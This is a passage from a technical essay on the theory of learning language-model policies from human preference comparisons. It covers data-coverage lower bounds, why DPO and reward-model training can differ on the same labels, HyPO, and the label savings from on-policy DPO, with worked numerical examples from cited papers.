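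Smaller differences in reward take more comparisons to detect. If C is better or worse than A by Δ instead of 1, it beats A with probability roughly ½ ± Δ/4, and the Hoeffding count becomes about 24/Δ². For Δ = 0.1, a learner that can choose its pairs needs about 2,400 comparisons, while a fixed dataset with p = 0.001 needs about 1.2 million.

Zhan and colleagues use this construction to prove the lower bound of order √((C_tr − 1)/n) from the previous section. When C_tr is at least 2, one trajectory makes up 1/C_tr of the data and has reward either ½ + x or ½ − x, while every other trajectory has reward ½. If x is of order √(C_tr/n) or smaller, no method can reliably tell from n comparisons which of the two rewards that trajectory has, so every method risks a loss of about x.

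The online learner's advantage depends on being able to show C to an annotator. If it can get responses only by sampling from the reference policy, it has to draw about 1/p of them before C appears. It can then submit C for labelling as often as needed. This saves labels, but the learner still needs about 1,000 unlabelled samples when p = 0.001.

### A direction that no comparison tests

With linear rewards, a dataset can contain every response and still provide no information about one of the reward parameters. Suppose each response is either short or long and either curt or polite, and its reward is the sum of θ₁ if it is long and θ₂ if it is polite. If annotators compare only responses of the same length, θ₁ cancels from every reward difference and so has no effect on the probability of any label.

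Let θ₁ be 1 in one world and −1 in the other, with the same θ₂ in both. With enough labels, the learner can estimate θ₂ to any precision. It still has to choose between long and short answers, and it loses at least ½ in one of the two worlds, for the same reason as before. If the four kinds of response are equally common in the data, the density ratio does not reveal this problem, just as it did not for the earlier dataset that compared only A with B and C with D.

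The data miss a direction u when u·(φ(y₁) − φ(y₀)) = 0 for every pair, or equivalently when Σu = 0, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences. Adding any multiple of u to the true weights leaves the probability of the whole dataset unchanged. The linear coverage coefficient is infinite for every policy whose average features differ from the baseline's along u. If the data miss k independent directions, choosing a sign for each separately gives 2^k worlds with the same data.

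Suppose a fraction f of the pairs compare a long response with an equally polite short one, and the rest differ only in politeness. The squared coverage coefficient for length is then 1/f, and the dataset needs about 29/f pairs to determine the sign of θ₁, or 29,000 at f = 0.001. A learner that can choose its pairs still needs only 29, and these determine the sign for every prompt because θ₁ is the same for all of them.

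### Why whole trajectories need coverage

Zhan and colleagues prove that step-wise coverage is not enough, using data that cover every single step but still miss a direction. In their example, an agent chooses between two actions and stays in the same state throughout. In a text version of the example, a response has two sentences, each formal or casual. Half the responses in the dataset are formal then casual, and the other half are casual then formal. In the first world, a formal sentence earns 1 and a casual one earns 0. In the second world, the rewards are reversed.

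Every response in the dataset contains exactly one formal sentence, so its total reward is 1 in both worlds and every label is a coin flip. The best response, with a total of 2, is entirely formal in the first world and entirely casual in the second. A method whose answers contain m formal sentences on average falls short of the best total by 2 − m in the first world and by m in the second, so it falls short by at least 1 in one of them. This happens even though each kind of sentence makes up half the data in both positions and the step-wise density ratio is only 2. If annotators scored each sentence separately, a single response would distinguish the two worlds.

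For step-wise bounds above 2, the proof makes one of the two trajectories rarer. For bounds between 1 and 2, it adds a second starting state where the data contain the best behaviour, and the guaranteed loss shrinks in proportion to the bound minus 1.

This result depends on how the data was generated. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that step-wise coverage of the best policy can be enough even when annotators compare whole trajectories. They assume that rewards add up over the steps and that the learner's function classes contain the true reward and can represent the value estimates the algorithm computes. They also assume that both trajectories in each pair come from one Markov policy, which picks each action based on the current state alone. The shortfall is then at most of order H²·√(C_st/n), up to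 logarithmic factors and constants of the preference model, where H is the number of steps and C_st is the step-wise coefficient.

The two theorems are compatible because no Markov policy could have produced the formal–casual dataset. The state never changes in that example, so a Markov policy would choose the second sentence independently of the first. If it kept the dataset's proportions of formal and casual sentences at each step, a quarter of its responses would be formal throughout, and comparing those with the mixed responses would soon show which world is the true one.

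This weaker requirement helps little with language models. The state of a language model normally includes all the tokens generated so far, so only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. The probability of reaching the last state and then choosing the last token is therefore the probability of the whole response. Bounding the density ratio at the last step also bounds it for whole responses, unless the reward functions have some structure, such as linearity, that connects one response to another.

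The assumption that rewards add up also matters. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which a trajectory is worth 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, such as a proof, where one wrong line makes the whole argument invalid. Even when the step-wise coefficient is at most 2, every offline learner needs on the order of 2^H trajectories. With 20 steps, it needs more than 260,000 to bring its expected shortfall below 1/8. Their theorem is for labels that give the outcome of each trajectory, but the bound also holds for Bradley–Terry comparisons, because a learner given two outcomes could generate the comparison itself.

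### What the KL penalty changes

The examples so far use plain expected reward. As noted in the first section, the extreme case disappears under the KL-regularised objective J, because if the reference policy never produces C, neither does the best policy π*. The offline learner then loses nothing by ignoring C.

The argument still holds when C is rare. Suppose the reference policy produces C with probability 0.001 and, by bad luck, the dataset contains no informative pair. The learner still has to give C some probability q. Its loss in each world is β times the KL divergence of its policy from that world's π*. A higher q reduces the loss where C is good and increases it where C is bad, so the worst-case loss is smallest when the two losses are equal. This happens at q = (β/2)·ln(Z₁/Z₂), where Z₁ and Z₂ are the normalising constants of the two worlds.

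| β | Probability of C under π* when C is good | Loss in J that no method can avoid in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.0006 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | above 0.999 | 0.41 |

At β = 1 the penalty keeps C rare even when it is the best response, so not knowing its reward causes almost no loss. At β = 0.1 the best policy answers C most of the time in the good world, so not knowing its reward causes a large loss. As β approaches 0, the unavoidable loss approaches ½, its value without the penalty. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of β in practice. For rewards on the scale of this example, thin coverage causes a large loss in that range.

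### The minimax rate for pairs from the reference policy

Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound for this setting. They consider policies of the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(θ·φ(x,y)),

where π* is the member with parameter θ*. Apart from terms that depend only on the prompt, the reward is then βθ*·φ(x,y).

The coverage number C(R) compares how much the features vary under π* and under other policies. A policy's coverage of π* is the variance of the features under π* divided by their variance under that policy, in the direction where this ratio is largest. C(R) is the largest value of this ratio among all policies whose parameter is within distance R of θ*. It is never larger than the worst density ratio, which can be as large as e^(2R).

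Now let a developer draw n independent pairs from the reference policy and have them labelled. Whatever estimator the learner uses, there is a θ* for which its expected error is at least of order

d·√(C(R)/n) in the 1-norm, and √(d·C(R)/n) in the p-norm for p between 1 and 2,

where d is the number of features. Both bounds stop growing at a constant when n is small. The number of labels needed for a given error is proportional to C(R).

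The hard problem for the 1-norm has one common response and d rare ones. With d = 10 and R = 10, the reference policy produces the common response 99.9% of the time and each rare one about once in 8,000 samples, while π* is nearly uniform over all eleven. Half the rare responses have a parameter a small amount τ above a shared value, the other half have one τ below it, and the learner has to find out which are which. In 10,000 pairs, only about 25 contain a rare response, or two or three for each rare response.

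The proof extends the two-world argument to many worlds:

1. Each world is a pattern of ups and downs over the rare responses. One can choose a set of patterns whose size M grows exponentially with d, so that any two of them differ in at least a fixed fraction of positions.
2. Let s be the total probability that the reference policy gives to the rare responses. A pair contains one of them with probability of order s, and a shift of τ changes the distribution of its label by an amount of information of order τ². The n labels together therefore carry at most about nsτ² of information about the pattern.
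3. By Fano's inequality, a learner that has to pick one of M equally likely patterns is wrong at least half the time if its information is below a fixed fraction of log M, which is of order d. Setting τ² to a small multiple of d/(ns) keeps it below.
4. A wrong pattern means an error of order τ in a fixed fraction of the d positions, so the total error is of order dτ, or d·√(d/(ns)). In this construction d/s is of the same order as C(R), which gives the bound.

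The proof takes β = 1. A smaller β makes the labels less sensitive to θ, so the bound still holds.

The choice of norm determines which reference policies are within distance R of the target. The 1-norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. Raising the parameter of one response by R makes that response dominant and all the others rare, so the learner has d numbers that are hard to estimate. Under the 2-norm, splitting the change between two responses creates a larger gap for the same distance. Raising one and lowering the other by R/√2 each puts them 1.41R apart, and only the lowered response is extremely rare. The learner then has one number that is hard to estimate, as in the example with a rare C. The factor d in the second bound cancels a 1/d inside C(R), so the error does not grow with the dimension.

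Kim and colleagues also state a lower bound for the policy itself: KL(π* ‖ π̂) is at least of order min(C(R)/n, 1/d²). Reaching a KL divergence of ε can therefore take C(R)/ε labels, whereas reaching a parameter error of ε takes C(R)/ε². The rates differ only because the KL divergence near π* grows with the square of the parameter error. This also explains why these lower bounds are consistent with the 1/ε upper bounds for J in the previous section.

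The bound is capped at 1/d², which makes it weak for small datasets. With 1,000 features, it guarantees only that the divergence is at least about one in a million, up to a constant, however few labels there are. The theorem describes how slowly an offline learner refines a policy that is already roughly right. The table above better shows how much a learner can lose by missing a good response altogether.

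The bound applies to pairs sampled from the reference policy. If another model wrote the responses, that model's coverage replaces C(R). The theorem does not cover pairs that a developer designs in advance. It also does not imply that new labels reduce the number of samples needed to find the best response for the first time. Kim and colleagues cite earlier results by Foster and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues that any learner starting from the reference policy, online or offline, can need about as many samples as the coverage coefficient to find the best response even once. The offline learner falls behind only after that, because poor coverage continues to increase the number of samples it needs for each further gain in precision.

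## A gap with the same labels, between DPO and a reward model with fresh samples

The lower bounds in the previous section hold for every method that uses a given set of labels. Song and colleagues prove that two such methods, DPO and the reward-model route, can still get different results from the same labels. They call the reward-model route online because it draws fresh responses from the current model. But it collects no new comparisons, so any advantage over DPO is not evidence that new labels help.

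Fresh responses matter because they let the reward-model method estimate the KL penalty, which is an average over the policy's own responses. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of responses in the dataset.

### How probability leaks to an unseen response

DPO fits a policy's implied reward, the reward for which that policy would be optimal, to the comparisons. Song and colleagues assume that the implied reward has mean squared error at most ε on responses from the reference policy, which also generated the responses in the dataset. This assumes more than comparisons can establish, because they determine only differences in reward, while the error bound also requires the level to be right. Even so, Song and colleagues prove that if the reference policy never produces some response, at least one policy meets the accuracy condition and has J = −∞.

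The proof needs one prompt and three responses. The reference policy produces A and B but never C, so π* also produces only A and B. Now take a policy whose implied reward is too low by √ε on both A and B. Its mean squared error is exactly ε. The implied reward contains the term β log π(y|x), so lowering it by √ε multiplies the probability by exp(−√ε/β). A and B together now have probability exp(−√ε/β), and the rest goes to C:

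π(C) = 1 − exp(−√ε/β).

With ε = 0.01, the typical error in the implied reward is 0.1. The leak is then about 10% at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1. Since the reference policy gives C probability zero, any leak makes the KL divergence infinite.

More labels on A and B would not reveal the leak. Because both probabilities fell by the same factor, their ratio is the same as under π*. The DPO loss depends only on that ratio, so it is identical for a leak of 10%, 63% or 99%. Song and colleagues make this argument for IPO, a related offline method with a squared loss, and show that some exact minimisers of its expected loss have J = −∞. The argument also applies to DPO.

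### The coverage each method needs

Global coverage rules out the infinite penalty. Song and colleagues prove that the DPO policy's shortfall in J is then at most of order C_glo·√ε, where C_glo is the global coverage coefficient.

The DPO policy is the best one for its own implied reward, so π* can beat it under the true reward only because of errors in the implied reward. The DPO policy's shortfall is at most the average error in the reward difference between a response from π* and one from the DPO policy. The accuracy condition, however, concerns responses from the reference policy. Switching to the other two policies multiplies the mean squared error by at most C_glo for each response in the pair, or C_glo² in total, so its square root grows by a factor of at most C_glo. Because ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the number of labels needed for a given shortfall grows with C_glo².

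For the reward-model route, Song and colleagues assume that every reward function in the class stays between −R' and R'. It follows that

KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R'/β,

where π̂ is the trained policy. One can see this by comparing π̂ with the reference policy, whose KL penalty is zero. Under the estimated reward, π̂ does at least as well as the reference policy. It can gain at most 2R' in estimated reward, so it cannot pay more than 2R' in penalty.

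Coverage is then needed only for policies within that KL distance. If C_KL is the largest density ratio among those policies, the shortfall is at most of order C_KL·√ε. In the example with A, B and C, every policy within a finite KL distance of the reference policy gives C probability zero. The two methods are therefore separated because C_KL is finite while C_glo is infinite.

### How much of the separation survives

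The result about DPO shows that a bad policy satisfies the accuracy condition, but not that training would end at that policy. Suppose a program stores one score per response and makes each probability proportional to exp(score). A gradient step on the DPO loss raises the winner's score by as much as it lowers the loser's, and it does not change C's score. If A and B start with equal scores, C's probability can only fall.

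In a simulation with 500 unrelated responses and labels on half of them, Song and colleagues did see DPO raise the average probability of the unseen half, so whether this happens evidently depends on details of the training setup. A shift towards unseen responses can also be correct. In a second simulation, 100 responses shared 16 features and the best response was absent from the data. Both DPO and the reward-model method correctly raised its probability, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data fell.

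The infinite penalty also depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, which a softmax over tokens does not produce. Suppose instead that the reference policy gives C a probability of one in a million and that all three rewards are 0. At β = 0.1, the policy that leaks 63% of its probability to C then has a KL divergence of about 8 from the reference. It loses about 0.8 in J, which is finite but still large for rewards of ordinary size.

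When every probability is positive, C_KL is hardly better than C_glo. Song and colleagues warn that a bounded KL divergence still allows an exponentially large density ratio, and a further calculation shows how close the two coefficients can be. Let p be the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response, so that C_glo = 1/p. A policy that gives this response probability q, and spreads the rest in proportion to the reference, has a KL divergence of at most q·log(1/p). With R' = 1 and β = 0.1, the permitted divergence is 20, so q can be as large as 20/log(1/p). If p is e^(−100), q can be a fifth, so C_KL is at least a fifth of C_glo and both are above 10⁴².

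Bounded rewards give a better coefficient without using the KL divergence. By the argument in the first section, the trained policy's density ratio is at most exp(2R'/β), which is about 485 million with the same numbers, however small p is. The same proof works with this coefficient, provided the true reward has the same bounds. So the reward-model route has a better guarantee than DPO when some responses are extremely rare, although the coefficient is still too large for the guarantee to be of much use in practice.

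All of this advantage comes from the limit on the rewards, which Song and colleagues impose on only one of the two methods. They acknowledge that the reward-model method would fail in the same way if its estimate for C could grow without limit. They argue that developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's output, whereas no natural class of policies keeps DPO's implied reward bounded everywhere. This fairly describes common practice in 2024. But χPO avoids the failure using the same labels and no fresh samples, so the gap does not extend to offline methods in general.

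### HyPO

Song and colleagues also prove that DPO gets the weaker coverage requirement if it considers only policies within a KL distance of 2R'/β from the reference. Nobody can filter a neural network's policies in this way, so they turn the constraint into a penalty. Their algorithm, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), maximises

DPO log-likelihood − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Each update uses a batch of the fixed comparisons for the likelihood and fresh unlabelled responses for the KL term. HyPO needs no reward model. (HPO, the other algorithm called hybrid preference optimisation, does collect new comparisons.)

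In 2024 they tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, using two small Pythia models. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.17% | 44.90 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.44% | 27.07 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.39% | 68.95 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.50% | 48.98 |

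These are averages over three training runs, with the win rates measured on 600 posts. The theory predicts the fall in KL, since DPO does not control the divergence on its own responses. The fresh samples made training slower, with HyPO taking four to five hours compared with one to two for DPO.

The results on general chat are harder to interpret. Both methods started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and were tested on two chat benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, HyPO scored 30.7% and DPO 28.4%, after correction for length. On MT-Bench, HyPO scored 8.09 and DPO 7.75, but the starting model had scored 8.10. HyPO's training also penalized long responses in these runs, while DPO's did not, so the KL term may not account for all of the difference.

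HyPO's win rate on TL;DR was lower than published results for PPO. Song and colleagues conclude that their theory may not explain every benefit of using a reward model, and suggest that a learned reward function may generalise better.

### Checking may be easier than writing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) takes up that suggestion, but begins with a theorem that seems to contradict it. If the reward class contains exactly the rewards that the available policies imply, and optimisation is perfect, DPO and the reward-model route have the same solutions, whatever the data cover. Both maximise the same likelihood over the same functions, and the closed form converts one solution into the other.

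The two results are compatible because a limit on the reward functions keeps the reward class from matching the policy class. The limit excludes the extreme rewards that a leaking policy implies. If the reward class included them, the reward-model method could also produce a leaking policy.

Swamy and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on a set of labels cannot contain more information about human preferences than those labels and the base model do, and that sampling from the policy adds none. Yet training with a reward model did better in their experiments. They used the DPO loss for both methods and changed only the training pairs. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the win rates on TL;DR against human-written summaries,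 with GPT-4o as judge. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, offline DPO reached 49.7%, or 52.2% after a second pass through the data. The online version reached 56.1% from the same starting model, and 59.3% when it started from the DPO policy.

They accept poor control of the KL divergence as one cause of the gap but doubt that it is the only one, because adding the KL penalty to DPO does not close the gap, some successful methods have no reference policy, and both sides of their experiment used the same penalty. Two differences between the sides weaken the last argument. The penalty inside the DPO loss acts only on the training responses, and the online pairs came from the model itself, while many other models wrote the offline pairs. When Swamy and colleagues repeated the test with offline pairs from the starting model, DPO reached 56.8% and the online version from the same start reached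 58.8%. This removed much of the gap, as the coverage account would predict. Online training from the DPO policy still reached 65.2%, which coverage of the original dataset does not obviously explain.

Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, fitting a good reward model takes fewer comparisons than fitting a good policy. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that is optimal for that simple reward model, while DPO has to choose among all policies, including many that are optimal only for complicated rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO without a reference policy would match the reward-model route if it could search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, provided the reinforcement learning step loses nothing. They do not prove how many fewer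 labels the smaller search needs.

Some of their measurements fit this account. Reward models assigned a higher likelihood to held-out comparisons than DPO's implied reward did. For the smaller model, the likelihoods were 0.593 and 0.526. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked good summaries about as well as a large one.

If this account is right, the advantage should disappear when judging a response is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. With two-word summaries, DPO reached 21.9% and a further round of online training reached 23.2%. In the other task, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human summary that the model cannot see. A good judge would have to know that summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. On this task, DPO scored 0.354 and the online version 0.352.

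Both predictions held, but other explanations also fit the results. When summaries are only two words long, a dataset has far fewer possible responses to cover. With ROUGE-L as the reward, the reward model is unlikely to learn it, and a poor reward model does little to help the online method.

### When the model cannot represent the answer

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Minhak Song and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) gives a third account of the gap, which doesn't depend on missing responses or a shortage of labels. (Yuda Song, who led the coverage paper, is a different researcher.) The paper studies what happens when the reward model or the policy cannot represent the right answer. It assumes unlimited comparisons of responses from the reference policy, perfect optimisation, and J as the measure of quality.

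| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains π* | both methods reach π* | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy class does not | the reward-model route is at least as good | either can win; equal if the classes match |

A small example shows how DPO does worse than a reward model with fresh samples when only the policy class is too small. Let the reference policy produce A, B and C equally often, let their rewards be 4, 2 and 0, and set β = 1. Suppose only two policies are available. The first implies rewards of 4, 0 and 2, which reverses B and C. The second implies 1, 0.5 and 0, which has the right order but gaps that are much too small. The first policy falls short of π* by 0.20 in J and the second by 0.48.

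The reward-model route learns the true reward and picks the first policy. DPO picks the second because that policy has an average loss of 0.47 on pairs of different responses, compared with 0.85 for the first. The first policy does badly on pairs that compare B with C, which make up a third of these pairs. This mistake lowers J only slightly, since the first policy answers A 87% of the time.

Shi and colleagues think the policy is more likely than the reward model to be too small, because a reward model only has to score a finished response, while a policy has to account for everything that might follow each token it chooses. What the policy has to learn therefore depends on the reference policy's behaviour as well as the reward. In an experiment with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, the reward-model route did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, and online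 DPO did better when they restricted the reward model instead.

The same entanglement can make DPO need more labels even when both classes contain the right answer. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses and d features per token, in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of the features. A reward model can use this sparsity to achieve a mean squared error of order k·log(d)/n on the compared pairs. DPO's target for the first token also includes the value of the second, which can involve all d features. DPO's error is therefore at least of order d/n once n is above roughly d². With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the two rates differ by a factor of about 14.

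This separation is limited in two ways. The fast rate is proved for an estimator that generally has to search over subsets of features. The practical alternative has a guarantee of order √(k·log(d)/n), which is no better than d/n wherever the lower bound for DPO applies. For the final policy's shortfall in J, the bounds separate the two methods only when n is below about d³/(k·log d).

Shi and colleagues also study online DPO with new labels, where annotators compare responses that depend on the current policy. If the reward class is adequate but the policy class is too small, new labels may not help. In one of their examples, online DPO ends at the same inferior policy as ordinary DPO, even with a sampling rule designed to bring its loss close to J. But if both classes are too small in the same way, online DPO can beat both ordinary DPO and the reward-model method. The model still cannot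 be right about every response, but comparing the responses it currently produces can move its errors to responses it seldom gives.

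## The case that labelling the model's own responses is enough

A fixed dataset fails when the reference policy rarely produces the responses that matter. One remedy is to collect new responses from the model as it trains. After a round of training, the model produces good responses more often, so a second batch should contain more informative pairs. The learner samples from the current model, has the pairs labelled, retrains and repeats, without deliberately seeking uncertain responses. Kim and colleagues, whose lower bound applies to every learner that uses only pairs from the reference policy, also proved that this loop escapes the bound. They call the effect coverage improvement.

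### How one batch improves the next

Their algorithm is on-policy DPO. In each round, the current policy writes two responses to each of n prompts, and an annotator labels the pairs. The learner then fits a new policy by minimising the DPO loss on that batch alone. The reference policy in the loss is always the original π_ref.

The policies π_θ, the target parameter θ* (of length at most R) and the coverage number C(r) are the same as in the lower bound. C(r) equals 1 at r = 0 and is at most e^(2r), so policies close to the target always cover it well.

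Suppose the current policy is within a radius r of the target. One round then works as follows.

1. With n labels, maximum likelihood predicts the annotator's choice probabilities with a mean squared error of order d/n, up to a logarithm. This average is over pairs from the current policy.
2. Errors in probability become errors in reward differences. The logistic function is flat for large differences, so this step can multiply the squared error by a factor of order e^(4βR).
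3. The two responses in a pair are independent draws, so the mean squared error in the reward difference is 2β² times the variance of (θ̂ − θ*)·φ under the current policy.
4. That variance is at least 1/C(r) times the variance under π*. If the features vary by at least λ in every direction under π*, the variance under π* is at least λ·‖θ̂ − θ*‖².

Together these steps bound the next radius in terms of the present one:

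r_next² = ξ·C(r), where ξ = 52·e^(4βR)·d·log(9βRKn/δ) / (λβ²n).

K is the number of rounds and 1 − δ is the confidence. The formula is for distances in the 2-norm. The first radius is R, because the learner starts from the reference policy. The learner does not need the later radii, since they appear only in the proof.

To illustrate the feedback numerically, suppose R = 5, β = 1/R and each batch has 40,000 labels. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ξ = R²/n. Suppose also that coverage grows exponentially with the radius, from C(0) = 1 to C(5) = 10,000.

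| Round | Radius before | Coverage C(r) | Radius after 40,000 labels | Labels that would halve the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 100 | 0.25 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.031 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 1.06 | 0.026 | 107,000 |

The first batch only halves the radius, but that cuts the coverage number from 10,000 to 100, and the second batch then divides the radius by ten. By the fourth round coverage is nearly perfect. Only ordinary noise in the labels remains, and another batch of the same size would not reduce it. If the learner took 120,000 labels on the reference policy's responses, as many as the first three rounds use, the same formula would give a radius of 1.44 instead of 0.031.

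But the first batch has to be large enough. With 10,000 labels, the radius after the first round is still 5, so the guarantee never takes effect.

### What the theorem guarantees

To prove a theorem from the recursion, Kim and colleagues need each round to shrink the radius by some factor η below 1, which requires √(ξC(r)) ≤ ηr at every radius between R and the final one. They assume that √C(r) is convex in r. A convex curve that lies below a straight line at two points stays below it between them, so they only need to check the inequality at R and at the final radius. If √C(r) is not convex, they can replace C(r) with any larger function whose square root is convex, such as e^(2r), but the first batch may then have to be bigger.

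Their Theorem 3.2 says that if n is above a certain multiple of C(R), then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy after K rounds satisfies

KL(π̂ ‖ π*) ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ max( e²ξ/η², R²η^(2K) ).

The second term falls geometrically with the number of rounds. The first is a floor that depends on the batch size but not on C(R). With β = 1/R, the floor is of order R²/n, up to logarithms and the factors d and 1/λ, whereas the offline lower bound is of order C(R)/n.

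Equal batches use more labels than necessary, as the last column of the table shows. Halving the radius takes a number of labels proportional to C(r)/r², which is large at the start because coverage is poor and large again at the end because the target is precise. In the example, batches of 40,000, 1,600, 640, 810 and 4,450 labels bring the radius down to 0.1, for a total of 47,500 labels, compared with 120,000 for three equal batches. Kim and colleagues prove a general version for coverage numbers that grow faster than r^(2+α) for some α > 0. The total is then of the order of the first and last batches combined, and the number of rounds before the last batch depends on R but not on the target error.

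Other work counts optimisation steps instead of labels. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Shi, Zhou and Du propose a method of sampling response pairs for which, according to Kim and colleagues, gradient descent on the DPO loss converges quadratically. This means the error after each step is proportional to the square of the previous error, so each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits. Shi, Zhou and Du's analysis gives every response its own parameter and assumes exact gradients, as if each step used infinitely many labels. It shows that the choice of pairs affects how fast training converges even with unlimited labels, but it cannot show how many labels a developer saves.

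### A million comparisons or 39,000

Corollary 3.3 puts the offline and on-policy counts side by side. It assumes that β is of order 1/R and that the number of features grows at most polynomially with R. To bring the parameter error down to ε, an offline learner with pairs from the reference policy needs at least on the order of

C(R)/ε²

labels. On-policy DPO needs batches of order max(R²/ε², C(R)) and about ln(R/ε) rounds, for a total of order

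max( R²/ε², C(R)·ln(R/ε) ),

where the notation hides logarithmic factors.

With the same coverage of 10,000, R = 5 and a target error of 0.1, the offline learner needs 10,000/0.01 = 1,000,000 comparisons. The on-policy learner needs batches of 10,000, because the coverage is larger than R²/ε² = 2,500, and ln(50) ≈ 3.9 rounds, for a total of about 39,000. Both counts leave out constants and hidden logarithms. A parameter error of 0.1 guarantees a KL divergence of at most 0.01 from π*, which at β = 0.2 means a shortfall in J of at most 0.002.

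The on-policy total is the larger of two terms, and they behave differently as the target error shrinks:

| Target error ε | Offline: C(R)/ε² | On-policy: C(R)·ln(R/ε) | On-policy: R²/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 16,000 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 39,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 62,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000,000,000 | 85,000 | 25,000,000 |

Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation. That is accurate for the factor that multiplies coverage, which is 1/ε² offline and ln(R/ε) on-policy, but not for the total number of labels, because the R²/ε² term remains. A parameter error of ε changes the log-odds of a label by only about βε, and detecting a change that small takes about 1/(βε)² labels however good the coverage is. In this example, the R²/ε² term is larger than the coverage term below about ε = 0.02. Both totals then grow a hundredfold for each extra decimal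 place of accuracy, and their ratio stays at C(R)/R², or 400.

A factor of 400 is still a big saving, and the true factor may be bigger, because the proof of the offline bound sets β = 1, where labels are more informative than at β = 1/R.

As the first row shows, the two learners need about the same number of labels to reach a rough answer, because both initially depend on the reference policy to produce informative responses. On-policy labelling helps once the model has begun to improve. If rewards vary by about 1 and β is 0.1, R is about 10, and C(R) could be anything up to e^20, or about 485 million. Xie and colleagues proved that learners that sample from π_ref cannot avoid this initial data requirement in the worst case.

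### What the proof assumes

The policy must be a softmax of a linear function of known features, and the policy class must contain π*. If the class does not contain π*, an extra error term remains. A language model fits this description only if training changes only the last layer. The previous section described a case where the policy class was too small and online DPO ended at the same inferior policy as ordinary DPO.

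The labels must be exact draws from the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. If the annotator has different preferences, on-policy DPO converges to those instead. Kim and colleagues note that repeated training on one AI annotator's signals can lead to overfitting or degeneracy. The theorem does not cover that risk, because it assumes an annotator who is always right on average.

The assumption that β is of order 1/R keeps the differences in reward bounded, so e^(4βR) is a constant. Without it, Kim and colleagues still show an advantage for on-policy DPO when β is below ¼ and the target error is small enough. The features must also vary in every direction under π*, and since their length is at most 1, λ cannot exceed 1/d.

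The constants are far too large for planning how many labels to collect. With ten features, βR = 1, a coverage number of 10,000, four rounds that each halve the radius and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 380 billion labels per batch, even with the best possible λ. A sharper proof might reduce this number a lot. The theorem is useful for showing how the number of labels changes with C(R) and ε, but even that comparison is with an offline learner whose pairs come from the reference policy. Kim and colleagues remove the dependence on coverage by mixing in pairs from a design that they compute before training.

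### Why the KL penalty helps a greedy learner

On-policy DPO is greedy, meaning that it acts on its best estimate and gives no bonus to uncertain responses. This is risky in ordinary bandit problems. Suppose there are two responses, A and C, and some unlucky early labels lead the learner to wrongly estimate a reward of 1 for A and 0 for C. Without a KL penalty, the greedy learner then always answers A. If both responses in each pair come from its own policy, every later comparison is A against A, so the new labels can't correct its estimates.

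The KL penalty prevents this. If a learner's estimated rewards lie between 0 and R, where R is now the range of the rewards, its policy is π_ref·exp(r̂/β)/Z. The exponential lies between 1 and exp(R/β), and so does Z, which is an average of such exponentials. Therefore

exp(−R/β) ≤ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(R/β).

The upper half of this bound appeared in the first section as a limit on how far π* can move. It also applies to every policy the learner might adopt by mistake. The lower half means that the learner never stops producing any response that the reference policy produces. In the example, where the reference policy answers A and C equally often, the mistaken learner still answers C 27% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it answers C only about once in 22,000 responses, so the guarantee still holds but is little help in practice.

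Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, build their analysis on this bound, with rewards between 0 and 1. In their online algorithm the learner fits a reward to all the comparisons so far and adopts the policy that is optimal for that estimate. Their regret is the sum over T rounds of the shortfall J(π*) − J(π̂_t). They prove that with high probability it is at most of order

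exp(1/β)·d_E·log(N·T/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d_E is the eluder dimension, which measures how often new pairs can still be surprising given the earlier ones. With a fixed d_E, a regret of order log T means an average shortfall of order log(T)/T, so a shortfall of ε takes about 1/ε comparisons, up to logarithms.

As in the offline analysis of Zhao and colleagues, the loss is proportional to the average squared error of the reward estimate under some policy between π̂ and π*. Zhao and colleagues used pessimism to control this intermediate policy. Wu and colleagues observe that it also satisfies the density-ratio bound, so they can take the average under the reference policy instead if they multiply the error by exp(1/β). With this extra factor, they need neither optimism nor pessimism.

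Two features of the result limit how far it applies to labelling the model's own responses. First, each pair contains one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, so a learner that wrongly dismisses C still sees it as often as the reference policy produces it. Second, the regret counts only the quality of the current policy's responses.

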